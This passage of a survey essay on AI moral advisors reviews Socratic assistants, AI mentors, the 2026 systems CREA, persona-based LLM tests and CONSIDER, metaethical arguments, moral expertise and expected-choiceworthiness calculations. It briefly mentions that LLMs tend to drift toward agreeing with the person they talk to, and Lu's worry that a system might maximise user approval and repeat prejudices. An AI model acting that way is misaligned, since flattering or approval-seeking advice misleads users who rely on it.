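This is a more realistic test for controversial questions, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. In the town that puts immigrants last, most people would count their own policy as acceptable. An evaluator who excludes it is making a moral judgement, as the designers of a moral filter do. This judgement is less demanding than picking one correct answer for every case, and people who disagree about the best answer can often agree on which answers are unacceptable.

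The survey also found that researchers rarely test the skills an advisor needs before it reaches a verdict. In almost every paper, they gave models short descriptions that already picked out the morally relevant facts. For example, they might tell a model that Mara's colleague has claimed £300 for taxi rides he never took. In practice, Mara would have a spreadsheet with hundreds of expenses, a few odd dates and a vague memory of seeing him on the bus. A good advisor would have to notice that something was wrong and work out what else she needed to know. Only three of the 69 papers included tests of whether models could tell when they needed more information.

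In 33 papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. But Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that investigated whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. If they had not, Mara could check every step of a sound argument for reporting her colleague and still not know what the advisor would recommend in the next case.

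## Advisors that question and argue instead of answering

A Socratic advisor asks questions and leaves the verdict to the user, so it is useful only if its questions help her reach a better one. Because the advisor gives no verdict of its own, nobody has to ask whether the reasons it states really produced one. Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed such an advisor in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* because they thought the other designs leave the user with too little to do.

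After entering her values, the user of a stated-values advisor only has to accept or reject its recommendations. She doesn't need to understand how her values lead to them, so her reasoning may not improve. Lara and Deckers also doubt that she would reconsider those values. People are already reluctant to change their values, and probably more so when a machine they trust has based its advice on them. If one person picks a Catholic version and another a utilitarian one, the software does nothing to bring them closer to agreement.

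Their objections to an external standard mainly concern machines that people obey, but some also apply to advisors. They point to the disagreement over which moral theory to build in, and they worry that a fixed standard would preserve the mistakes of its time. A machine built in the nineteenth century might still be passing on that century's views about slavery and women.

Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer cannot notice what matters in a new situation. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds some unknown creatures on a beach that look just like them. If one spoke as he was about to drop it into boiling water, he might be moved to stop, whereas a computer would go on treating it as a mussel. This argument is weaker now, because a current language model would almost certainly remark on a talking mussel. Lara and Deckers could reply that remarking on it is not the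 same as caring about it, but an advisor may only need to remark on it.

### Six tasks for a Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers give their assistant six tasks:

- It checks the facts behind a moral judgement and tells the user when the evidence is against her.
- It asks what she means by unclear words, and warns her that terms such as "person" or "guilt" have several meanings.
- It points out fallacies and contradictions in her argument.
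- It tells her what the main ethical theories imply about the issue, and when her view departs a long way from common sense or the law.
- It warns her if she is tired, hungry or somewhere too noisy to think.
- It advises her on how to carry out her decision.

The user offers an answer, the assistant examines it, and the user decides whether to keep it. Lara and Deckers take this model from Plato's Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own ideas. They drop Plato's view that such ideas are knowledge people already have from earlier lives.

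Some older teaching software worked in a similar way. One program was about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. Every so often the program asked whether the doctors should respect his wish, then showed the students material that might change their minds.

Here is an invented example of how Lara and Deckers' assistant might work. Mara says she has decided not to report her colleague for false taxi claims. The assistant asks why, and she answers that £300 is nothing to the firm. It then asks, "Would it be all right for anyone on your team to take £300?" She says no, but adds that he has two children and would be sacked. Drawing on the staff handbook, the assistant tells her that people who own up and repay the money usually get a written warning, which she didn't know.

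Mara still thinks reporting her friend would be disloyal. The advisor asks, "Do you mean that you should protect a friend whatever he does, or that you should give him a chance to explain first?" She means the second. The advisor then says, "In March you said the firm should report a contractor who had overcharged it by about the same amount. What's the difference?" Mara eventually admits that she just didn't like the contractor.

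Mara decides to talk to her colleague and report him if he hasn't owned up by Friday. The assistant mentions that it is nearly midnight and she has slept badly, and suggests she look at the decision again in the morning. Then it offers to help her plan what to say to him.

The assistant never said what she ought to do, but she changed her plan. She could also have removed the double standard by finding a real difference between the two men, or by deciding that she had been too hard on the contractor. Lang's co-reasoning also uses questions, but mainly to find out which values the user holds, while Lara and Deckers want the user to ask whether she should hold them.

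### Lara's revised version

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the proposal further and named the assistant SocrAI. Neutrality is central to his version, so SocrAI would have only procedural values, which concern how people reason, and no substantive values, such as equality or loyalty. It would require judgements to be consistent, conceptually precise and based on facts. Lara thinks limiting SocrAI to procedural values also makes it easier to program, because standards of reasoning conflict less often than moral principles do.

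He also added cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels. Unlike compassion, it doesn't include a wish to help. SocrAI would develop it with virtual reality. Mara might use a headset to experience the meeting with her manager from her colleague's perspective. Lara would have the characters represent roles instead of particular personalities, to reduce bias.

In the earlier paper, Lara and Deckers had proposed giving the software a personality and emotional tone like the user's to make it more persuasive. By 2021, Lara thought this could make users dependent on the assistant or help a malicious designer manipulate them. SocrAI would therefore have no human or animal form and wouldn't imitate emotions. To build trust, it would instead let users stop the conversation at any point and ask where its information came from.

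Lara compared SocrAI with a human teacher who uses the same method. The software would be available at any hour and could process more information, but in 2021 he expected it to be slow and clumsy in conversation. LLMs have since removed most of that drawback, but being questioned can still be unpleasant. Lara hopes that people will value conclusions they have worked out for themselves and be more willing to act on them. He concedes, though, that the people willing to take part will be those who already share some of Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living, which may leave out the people who most need the assistant.

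### Many mentors instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels like the idea of a Socratic partner but think Lara and Deckers left out most of Socrates. He was a philosopher with views of his own, whereas Lara and Deckers's assistant is more like a "neutral librarian". Volkman and Gabriels doubt that a machine with only a thin set of reasoning rules could show better moral judgement than a clever teenager.

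They also reject the "oracle", a machine that delivers the right answers. Besides arguing that people couldn't check those answers, they say an oracle would require knowledge nobody has. They cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most people condemned it, and many went on condemning it after they had run out of reasons. It is hard to say what an oracle should answer. If it reflected what people care about in morality, perhaps its answers should be as confused as theirs. But some people can explain and defend their view of the case much better than others, and Volkman and Gabriels think technology could improve that ability even if nobody knows the right answer.

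They propose a set of "AI mentors", each trained in one tradition of moral thought. These might include a virtual Epictetus (a Stoic), a virtual Confucius, and several modern thinkers, including rivals within the same tradition. The mentors would argue with the user and with each other. If Mara asked about her colleague, the Stoic might ask which parts of the situation she can control, and the Confucian might ask what her position in the firm requires of her. The record of these conversations would be like a book that she helps to write and can edit.

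Building such mentors is technically plausible. Volkman and Gabriels mention a project that trained GPT-3, an early LLM, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and experts on Dennett often mistook its sentences for his. But a good imitation of a philosopher is not necessarily a good teacher. Volkman and Gabriels would judge the mentors by how clearly, cogently, deeply and sensitively their users take part in moral discussion, as a philosophy department judges its students. They say only evidence can show whether the mentors help.

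They accept that several competing mentors could make moral decisions harder, but they think philosophers are supposed to do that. This is reasonable for someone who wants to become wiser over several years, but less helpful to Mara if she has to decide by Friday.

### What recent projects measured

Researchers have begun to build systems that question users or argue over moral problems. Three teams published such work in 2026, but none reported ratings from ordinary users or measured whether users' judgement improved.

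*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes CREA, a system that uses a 20-step procedure based on Rawls's reflective equilibrium and the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how people revise their ideas when experience doesn't fit them. An LLM first gives an intuitive judgement about a dilemma and checks it against ethical principles. If the judgement and principles agree, it skips most of the remaining steps. If they conflict, it looks for alternatives and scores the reasons for and against each. It adopts a judgement whose support exceeds the opposition by at least 30 points, and otherwise goes through another round of adjustment.

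Kim and Ahn ran four versions of CREA 500 times each, on 20 dilemmas. In the simplest version, one model carried out the whole procedure. Dividing the work among specialised agents that all used the same model did not improve the advice, but having four other models suggest principles and counterarguments did. The fullest version, which could also look up ethical texts and its own past cases, scored 4.83 out of 5 for how well it justified its advice, about 0.2 points more than the simplest.

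The five LLMs that produced the advice also scored it, so these figures may partly reflect biases the models share. In an earlier study of the same procedure, five human experts gave it 3.85 out of 5 for following the steps properly, while the models gave it 4.25. Kim and Ahn say that their scores don't establish that the advice is morally right, and that its effect on users is unknown.

CREA is also only partly Socratic, because it ends with a recommendation. The models object and revise, which Lara and Deckers wanted the user to do. Mara could learn from reading the record, but she could also read only the recommendation.

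Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, tested how an LLM's assigned character affects how it helps. They had five models each play four characters: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor, and a "virtue exemplar" who combines the other three approaches. In each character, the models discussed six problems, including a pregnant woman's prenatal diagnosis and an employee's discovery of fraud. The researchers scripted three user turns for each problem, the last asking what the model would choose in the user's place, and no real users took part. The sample size of 360 is the number of AI replies (5 models × 4 characters × 6 problems × 3 turns).

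Two coders rated about a fifth of the conversations on six qualities, such as respect for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge. The lead researcher rated the rest alone. The coders did not see which character each model was playing, but they could probably recognise a Socratic questioner.

| Character | Average rating (out of 7) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.950 | 4.599 |
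| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 4.864 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 5.363 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 3.125 |

The Socratic questioner had the highest average, but Wu and colleagues named the virtue exemplar the best overall. To get the final score, they multiplied each average by a measure of how even the six ratings were:

final score = average × (1 – standard deviation ÷ average) = average – standard deviation

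The standard deviation measures how far the six ratings spread around their average. The Socratic questioner lost 1.351 points because it rated well for prompting thought but poorly for responding to emotion, while the virtue exemplar lost only 0.276. The ranking depends on a decision to penalise uneven performance. That penalty may be sensible for someone in distress, but a person who wants a demanding discussion might prefer the questioner.

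Wu and colleagues conclude that the Socratic character was better at prompting reflection on problems such as a loss of meaning in life, but they measured only whether its replies looked likely to prompt reflection.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER for disputes over subjects such as abortion, immigration and war (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). People often avoid discussing these subjects because their opinions are tied to their identity and they can lose friends by disagreeing. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base their aim on John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view may be true, may be partly true, or may at least help people understand their own view. They don't count users moving towards the middle as a success.

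CONSIDER has five stages. The user picks a specific question, then explains her view and her reasons to an AI agent, which writes a summary for her to correct. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and non-negotiable commitments. Another agent argues with her from that profile. Finally, the system analyses the conversation and shows her where the two sides agreed and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

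The designers fix the opposing profile before the argument starts because LLMs tend to adapt to the person they are talking to. Without a fixed profile, the opponent might gradually give in or just argue the opposite of whatever the user says. This seems a useful addition to Lara and Deckers' design, whose assistant can find a contradiction in Mara's view but doesn't have to present a competing view.

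Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and warned that users might come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with people, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether any of this happens, or whether the tool clarifies anyone's values.

A proper test would need human volunteers. Researchers could randomly assign them to use a Socratic advisor, read an essay or do neither, and a month later ask them all to write about a new dilemma without help. Graders who didn't know which group each writer was in could look for factual errors, contradictions and objections the writer had missed. This would show whether those who used the advisor reasoned better by those standards, though not whether their conclusions were morally right.

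### How neutral the procedure is

Even the graders in that test would need a view of what good reasoning is, and so do the designers of a Socratic advisor. Lara answers that standards of reasoning commit a designer to much less than moral verdicts do. For example, a designer can require consistency without taking a side on abortion.

This is largely right about contradictions and factual errors. When the assistant reminded Mara about the contractor, it showed her that two of her judgements conflicted, but didn't tell her which to give up. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept the question and being told what the handbook says, although they might disagree about how much the handbook matters.

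Consistency is still a value. Lara and Deckers say so themselves when they argue that computers can't be moral agents, since someone who denies that consistency is good has made no logical mistake. Volkman and Gabriels add that inconsistency can be good, and give the example of killing in self-defence, which breaks the rule against killing. But a person who thinks killing is wrong except in self-defence isn't contradicting herself. The example does show that someone has to judge which cases are alike, and that can be a moral question. Mara might think a friend and a contractor are different because people owe more to their friends.

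Some of the assistant's other standards more clearly favour particular moral theories. Lara and Deckers object to a user who defends one act because it makes everyone happier and another because it respects a person whatever the consequences. Their assistant would ask him for a single ultimate criterion that makes sense of both judgements. But many philosophers think there are several basic duties and no further principle that ranks them. If the user held this view, the assistant would treat it as a flaw in his reasoning.

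Telling users when they depart from common sense is also less neutral than it sounds. The assistant would have warned early opponents of slavery but not people who accepted it. Lara and Deckers intend the warning only as a prompt to think more carefully, but the assistant would still be asking dissenters to do more thinking than everyone else.

In his revised version, Lara goes further and says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. He regards this as a formal requirement of morality, but an egoist would reject it, as would someone who thinks her own nation matters more. Those who accept it still have to decide who counts as "everyone". If Mara asks whether to eat chicken, a designer has to choose whether the headset shows her the farmer's life, the hen's or both.

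Lara needs some requirement of this kind to answer another objection, that if SocrAI has no moral values, it might only make people better at defending whatever they already think. He replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail tests of consistency, precision and factual accuracy. That may be true, but a well-informed bigot who applies his principles consistently would pass them all. Equal consideration would rule him out because it is a moral principle.

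The choice of questions matters even when each question is fair. The question about the contractor pushed Mara towards reporting her colleague. Asking whether she would want a friend to report her for the same thing would have pushed her the other way. Both questions test consistency, but a short conversation may have time for only one. A designer could have the assistant ask a question from each side and explain why it chose them, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

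Volkman and Gabriels don't ask each mentor to be neutral, so their design depends on the choice of mentors. They want the collection to come close to a free market of ideas, governed by tolerance and mutual respect. But white supremacists have a tradition and a literature too, and a designer who leaves them out makes a moral judgement, though one that most people would share. A wide collection is still less partial than a single book. CONSIDER offers less variety, since each user meets one opponent, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that biases in LLMs could limit the range of opponents it creates. They also admit that the idea of improving people's views through open individual debate comes from the liberal tradition and may not suit every culture.

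The reply therefore works for the checks on facts and contradictions, which are compatible with almost every moral theory. It fails for the single ultimate criterion and for equal consideration, which are both disputed within ethics. A designer could drop the single criterion and present equal consideration as one view among several, but would then have to accept that some users will reason carefully and still reach terrible conclusions.

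### Whether constructivism fits best

An advisor could be neutral between moral views and still take a side in metaethics. Wu and colleagues unintentionally show this in their example of a reply that deserves full marks for value neutrality. The AI declines to say what is right because "value judgments are subjective", which a realist would call a controversial philosophical claim. An advisor can decline to answer without saying whether there is a right answer. Lara comes close to the same mistake when he says that SocrAI, unlike Socrates, would not hold that people should aim at objective and universal truth.

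Constructivism might seem the natural basis for a Socratic advisor, because it makes what is right depend on a procedure rather than on facts that exist independently of it. Lara draws on an account of moral enhancement that Owen Schaefer and Savulescu based partly on Rawls, the best-known constructivist. Kim and Ahn describe their two sources, Rawls and Piaget, as "constructivist rather than foundationalist".

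These connections are weaker than they look. Lara and CREA take mainly reflective equilibrium from Rawls, and realists can use that method too. Piaget's constructivism is a theory of how people build their understanding, not of what makes moral claims true.

The usual constructivist procedure also differs from a conversation with an advisor. Unlike Rawls's imagined citizens, Mara knows who she is, and nobody else has to agree with her. Kantian constructivists, who want rules that bind everyone, would find her conversation incomplete. Equal consideration would bring it closer to what they want, but Lara also says that several irreconcilable views can pass SocrAI's tests.

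Humean constructivists, who start from the attitudes people happen to have, can accept this more easily. Their view fits the model well, but on this point it is close to a subjectivism based on what each person would value after careful reflection. Realists can also use a Socratic advisor to remove errors, but they need a reason to think that more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true.

Suppose Mara and a friend talk to the advisor about the taxi claims. They get the facts right, remove every contradiction and consider each other's point of view. Mara still thinks she should give her colleague a chance to own up, and her friend thinks Mara should report him at once. A realist will say that at least one of them is wrong. A subjectivist can say that each is right by her own values, and a Humean constructivist may agree. A Kantian will say they haven't finished reasoning. The advisor can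 ask them more questions, but its procedure doesn't give them a way to decide which of these philosophers to believe.

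## Realism or subjectivism as a foundation

Mara and her friend can leave that question open, but the people who build their advisor may have to take a side. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, argue that the designers' view of morality affects how much harm an advisor can do, and that neither realism nor anti-realism makes a good foundation. They define anti-realism broadly, but most of their objections to it concern subjectivism. Their argument has roughly these steps:

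1. If realism is true, moral advice is correct only if it matches the moral facts.
2. Nobody has a reliable method for discovering those facts.
3. A realist advisor would therefore often give false advice, and would present it as fact.
4. People who trusted it could do wrong that they would otherwise have avoided.
5. If anti-realism is true, moral judgements rest on people's attitudes, and the advisor's judgement is one opinion among many.
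6. Users would then have no reason to prefer its opinion to their own.
7. So a realist advisor is dangerous, and an anti-realist advisor has no clear purpose.

Klincewicz and Frank compare the realist advisor to a moral microscope and the anti-realist one to an automated food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are ultimately a matter of taste. When a critic praises a restaurant and a customer hates the food, the critic's training doesn't make the customer wrong. Klincewicz and Frank conclude that the anti-realist advisor currently carries fewer serious risks, because its advice isn't presented as moral fact, but they doubt that anyone needs a moral critic.

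### The liver transplant in both versions

Their example of a dangerous mistake is wrong advice about which of two people should get a liver transplant. Suppose, for instance, that a hospital has one liver. Anna will probably die within a week without it, while Paul can probably wait two months. Anna damaged her liver by drinking, and Paul inherited his disease. Their doctor is inclined to choose Anna because her need is more urgent.

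The doctor asks a realist advisor, which replies that Paul ought to have the liver because people who cause their own illness have a weaker claim to treatment. It presents this as a moral fact it has discovered. The doctor can check whether Anna drank, but she cannot use a scan or blood test to check whether drinking weakens Anna's claim. She trusts the advisor and gives the liver to Paul, and Anna dies. If the advisor was mistaken about the moral facts, the doctor has done something wrong that she would have avoided without its advice.

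The food critic also favours Paul, but adds that this reflects the values its designers gave it. The doctor asks why the designers' opinion of drinkers should count for more than hers. The advisor can't give a reason, so she gives the liver to Anna, as she would have done without its advice.

### How dangerous a realist advisor would be

Klincewicz and Frank support the second step by comparing ethics with chemistry. If a theory predicts a molecule with certain properties, chemists can test the prediction by experiment. Moral theories are much harder to test. Some realists, such as David Brink, think wide reflective equilibrium can do for ethics what a similar process of mutual adjustment does for science. Foundationalists disagree because they think moral knowledge rests on a few basic beliefs that support all the others. Engineers would have to choose between these methods before they could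 look for any moral facts, and if they chose foundationalism, they would also have to pick the basic beliefs.

This is a good reason for caution about hard questions, but it is less convincing about easy ones, which a realist will say people can already answer. Klincewicz and Frank concede in a note that a partly accurate method would reduce the risk.

The fourth step also depends on how good the user's own judgement is. Suppose there is a right answer in cases like Anna's, and the doctor finds it 70% of the time. If she always follows an advisor that finds it 60% of the time, she will make more mistakes than before. If the advisor finds it 80% of the time, she will make fewer, although it will still be wrong in one case in five. But nobody can measure the doctor's accuracy or the advisor's without an agreed list of right answers. So the argument shows only that nobody could be confident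 that a realist advisor wouldn't make people act worse. That may be enough to rule out using one for decisions about who lives.

The third step wrongly assumes that a realist would build a machine that issues verdicts. Realism is the view that there are moral facts, which doesn't imply that engineers know them or that software should announce them. A realist who worries about getting the facts wrong could build an advisor that presents the case for Anna, then the case for Paul, and shows the doctor which premise is least certain. Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant would suit this kind of realist, and so would Klincewicz's earlier reasoning engine if it presented arguments from rival theories.

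An anti-realist advisor can also do harm. If realism is true and Anna ought to have the liver, giving it to Paul is equally wrong whether a realist or an anti-realist advisor persuaded the doctor. The critic's disclaimer helps only if it makes the doctor more sceptical, and it may not, since even advice without a supporting argument swayed people in the ChatGPT experiment. The danger therefore seems to come from confident verdicts that nobody can check, and both realist and anti-realist designers can build machines that give them.

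### Whether an anti-realist advisor has a purpose

Klincewicz and Frank use the term "existential problem" for the doubt about why anyone would build an anti-realist advisor. Their one exception, given in a note, is that the advisor could supply empirical information, such as the likely consequences of an act.

The exception covers much of what people want from advice. The doctor chose Anna partly because she assumed that another liver would arrive in time for Paul. An advisor could check the hospital's records and find that only one liver in the past year suited Paul's blood type. If so, Paul too will probably die without this liver, and the doctor has a reason to reconsider her choice, whether or not she is a realist.

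The advisor could also point out inconsistencies in her reasoning, as the Socratic assistant did when it reminded Mara about the contractor. Even a food critic can give useful facts. Someone who hates coriander has a reason to listen when a critic who likes it warns that the soup is full of it, although neither of them is wrong about the taste.

Beyond facts and consistency, the sixth step depends on which kind of anti-realism is true. It fits the crudest subjectivism, on which whatever the doctor approves of now is right for her, so she can't be mistaken and no advisor can correct her. She can be mistaken on an idealised version, such as one based on what she would want with full information. If she would choose Paul once she knew how rarely suitable livers arrive, choosing Anna was wrong even before anyone told her. An advisor that could predict her informed judgement would give her a reason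 to doubt her present one.

Relativists can say something similar. If the standards of the medical profession determine what a doctor ought to do, software that has processed all of the profession's guidelines may apply them more accurately than she does. Error theorists have to hold that claims about who ought to get the liver are false, whether they come from the doctor or the advisor, but an error theorist who wants to save as many lives as possible can still use the advisor's help.

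Klincewicz and Frank also worry that an anti-realist advisor would give people the impression that morality is arbitrary, especially if the advisor contradicted itself. They think designers would have to ensure that users could distinguish anti-realism from the idea that anything goes. Philosophers can do this easily enough. An expressivist, for example, will say that "anything goes" is itself a moral opinion, and one she rejects. Psychologists would have to test whether ordinary users see the difference.

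If designers still think an anti-realist advisor is worth building, they face what Klincewicz and Frank call the practical problem of giving it basic values without choosing them arbitrarily. Klincewicz and Frank expect designers to fall back on the accepted values of their time and place, or on their own quirks, and the technology may then entrench those values. Technology can express a value, as a wheelchair ramp on a government building expresses a commitment to equal access. It can also change what people do, as when a dating app steers users who want long relationships towards short ones.

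They add that such an advisor would only persuade people of things they already believe. That may be true of widely accepted values, but it doesn't follow if the values are the designers' quirks. A design team that blames drinkers could change the mind of a doctor who doesn't. Realist designers face much the same problem, since they also have to rely on somebody's moral judgement.

### Bias in the advisor

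People's moral judgements often change for reasons that seem irrelevant. Klincewicz and Frank describe an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save 200. Participants tended to prefer the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the certain option, participants tended to prefer the gamble.

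People also neglect probabilities. If an outcome is frightening enough, they will pay almost as much to avoid a tiny chance of it as to avoid a much larger one. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the public feared flying far more than the risk justified.

According to Klincewicz and Frank, bias is a bigger problem for realists than for anti-realists, because realists may build an illusion into the advisor and present it as a moral fact. An anti-realist may see little difference between a moral belief and a moral bias, and on that view an advisor with built-in biases would not make matters worse. But Klincewicz and Frank also warn that politicians and medical boards might take such an advisor seriously because they assume it has no biases.

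Their account understates what anti-realists can say about bias. A person whose choice depends on whether she reads "200 will be saved" or "400 will die" is treating one decision in two ways, and may well be embarrassed when someone points it out. A subjectivist can define a bias as an influence on someone's judgement that she would reject if she noticed it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method for allocating kidneys relies on much the same idea.

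Cases are harder when people disagree about whether something is a bias. Klincewicz and Frank include "fairness effects" in their list: people accept a risk more readily when they think everyone shares it fairly. But a person may care about fairness on reflection, and many moral theories say that she should. A realist who removed this effect from an advisor might be removing a moral insight. A subjectivist would ask whether the user still cares about fairness after thinking it over, which is easier to find out.

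### What is left of the argument

The case against realism is still a good reason for designers not to let an advisor issue confident verdicts on disputed moral questions when they can't check those verdicts. The case against anti-realism still identifies a limit on what a subjectivist advisor can do. Suppose the doctor knows all the facts, has no inconsistent beliefs, and still thinks that drinkers deserve to die first. The advisor can't give her a reason to change her mind that starts from anything she cares about, and can at most tell her that other people disagree.

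A realist advisor could tell her that she is wrong, but if she asked how it knows, it would have no good answer, according to the second step of the argument. In practice the two advisors would be in a similar position with her. The safety of an advisor therefore seems to depend less on metaethics than Klincewicz and Frank suggest, and more on whether it gives verdicts or reasons.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, accepts their account of the two risks and extends it to future AI systems that make moral decisions themselves. Lu thinks an expressivist system might learn which answers people approve of and try to maximise their approval. It would adapt to different cultures, but it would also repeat their prejudices and have no principled way to settle conflicts between them. An error-theoretic system might treat morality as a useful fiction and pursue a substitute, such as the lowest score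 on an index of harm. If the substitute led to absurd results, the system might have no principled way to recognise the error. A realist system might try to infer the one true account of what humans value, and then rigidly impose harmful policies because its account was incomplete.

These problems are more serious for machines that act than for advisors, whose users can refuse a bad recommendation. Each theory is also only loosely connected to the behaviour that Lu describes. Expressivism doesn't require anyone to build a machine that seeks approval. An expressivist engineer who hates racism can train her system to oppose racism, however popular it is. The three cases are perhaps more useful as warnings about three ways of building a system.

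### What a moral expert would be good at

The doctor trusts a radiologist to read scans because the radiologist is an expert. If she is to trust a moral advisor for a similar reason, the advisor has to be an expert in something, and realists and subjectivists disagree about what that is.

For a realist, a moral expert is someone who gets the moral facts right more often than other people. Such experts may exist, but they are hard to identify. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest looking at how often a supposed expert answers moral questions correctly, or at whether people who followed the expert's advice now live better lives. The first test requires already knowing the correct answers, and the second requires a view of what makes a life better.

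For a subjectivist, expertise is mostly skill with facts and inference. Peter Singer described this kind of skill in *Moral experts* (1972), a reply to sceptics such as the philosopher C. D. Broad, who had written that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer (2024) recalls that he took Broad's remark at face value and replied that expertise doesn't require special information. In the version reprinted in Singer's *Writings on an Ethical Life*, a person wondering whether to eat meat has to gather facts, select the relevant ones, combine them with her moral views, and watch for bias, such as her own wish to go on eating meat. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

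Singer's procedure does not require mind-independent moral facts, because the person can start from whatever moral position she holds. A subjectivist can therefore accept all four tasks, even though Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, counts Singer among the realists. Software can already help with these tasks. Selecting the relevant facts is the most delicate, since deciding that Anna's drinking is relevant is already a moral judgement.

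Lohmar notes that the debate over whether moral experts exist has focused on whether people disagree too much about morality, and whether morality is objective enough. Rodríguez-López and Rueda make three replies to the worry about objectivity:

- It assumes that realism is false, which realists deny.
- Subjective judgements can also be better or worse, as they are in the criticism of literature, music and film.
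- Economists and genetic counsellors are experts although their advice depends partly on value judgements.

The second reply is that the food critic comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because people do have reasons to consult good critics. This is only partly convincing. A film critic can help someone notice things that make a film more enjoyable, but if she still finds it dull, she hasn't made a mistake. When the doctor is choosing between two patients, people want to be able to say that she has made a mistake even if she is content with her decision.

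Rodríguez-López and Rueda adopt a definition that suits both accounts, on which a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do. The realist's expert meets the first condition, and their candidate for the second is SocrAI, Lara's Socratic assistant. They don't think it matters much whether software really understands anything, as long as it can point out an ambiguous word or a gap in an argument.

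Richter is more doubtful about artificial experts, because developers have no ground truth to train one on and software can't take responsibility for a decision. He also rejects simple subjectivism and expressivism, borrowing the objection that judging something to be right doesn't make it right. That is a good objection to the crudest subjectivism but not to the idealised kind.

His own account relies on the philosopher Alison Hills's distinction between knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why. Suppose the advisor has convinced the doctor that Paul should get the liver, and Paul's brother then offers to donate part of his own. The doctor won't know what to do if she has only memorised the conclusion, but if she understands that Paul had priority because no other liver was likely to arrive in time, she will see that this reason no longer applies and that Anna can have the liver.

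Richter thinks moral experts also need to test principles against counterexamples. A utilitarian might approve of a health service saving money by refusing expensive treatment to the elderly. But the policy seems to deny old people equal respect, and its supporters might not want to be in the position of the patients it excludes. An advisor that raises such objections can be useful whether the objections reveal a moral fact or only show the user what she cares about.

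### Dividing confidence between moral theories

Someone still has to decide what happens when principles conflict. The developers of one program that Richter discusses decided in advance that a duty can override a calculation of consequences. Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should respond to disagreement between moral theories by making machines fundamentally uncertain about morality.

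The best-known method of this kind is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An act's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. A person's credence in a theory is how confident she is that the theory is correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, a post on an internet forum, explains how to combine the two in a weighted sum, with the user's credences as the weights:

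expected choiceworthiness of an act = (credence in theory 1 × its score for the act) + (credence in theory 2 × its score for the act) + …

Suppose the doctor still believes that Paul can wait for another liver, but is unsure which of two moral theories is correct. Under the first, the most urgent patient should have priority. Under the second, people who caused their own illness should go to the back of the queue, but breaking this rule is less serious than leaving a dying patient is under the first theory. The figures are invented.

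| Theory | Doctor's credence | Score for choosing Anna | Score for choosing Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency first | 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Responsibility first | 0.6 | 20 | 50 |

Anna = (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 20) = 52

Paul = (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 50) = 30

The advisor recommends Anna, although the doctor thinks the theory favouring Paul is more likely to be correct. Choosing Paul would be a very serious wrong if the urgency theory is correct, and a 40% chance of committing that wrong outweighs a 60% chance of committing a smaller one. People reason the same way when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

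The calculation works only if a point means the same in both theories. But the responsibility theory doesn't define how its points compare with those of the urgency theory. If the advisor triples the responsibility points, that theory still ranks Paul above Anna by the same proportion. But Anna now scores 40 + 36 = 76 and Paul scores 90, so the advice changes. Sepielli (2018) counts this difficulty among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The others are whether people can sensibly assign probabilities to moral claims, and what they should do if they are also uncertain about how to act under moral uncertainty, which could lead to an endless regress.

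One response is to rescale the theories so that their scores vary by the same amount, a method called variance voting. If the advisor does this using only the choice between Anna and Paul, both theories have the same gap between the two patients. The advisor then always follows the theory with the higher credence, so it recommends Paul. This treats the theories equally, but it ignores the possibility that the choice matters more on one theory than on the other. Accounting for that possibility was a large part of the original method's appeal.

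In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) pointed out that many moral theories don't tell people to maximise expected value, and that even those concerned only with consequences are hard to combine. For example, total utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. A policy that leads to many more people with fairly happy lives could raise the total and lower the average, and there is no obvious way to weigh the gain in one against the loss in the other.

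There are also engineering difficulties. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) note that different theories need different representations of a situation. A utilitarian calculation for the transplant needs survival rates, while a theory about promises needs a record of whether anyone has already promised Paul the liver. They also want decisions to cover sequences of actions, since a choice today affects which ones are available next month.

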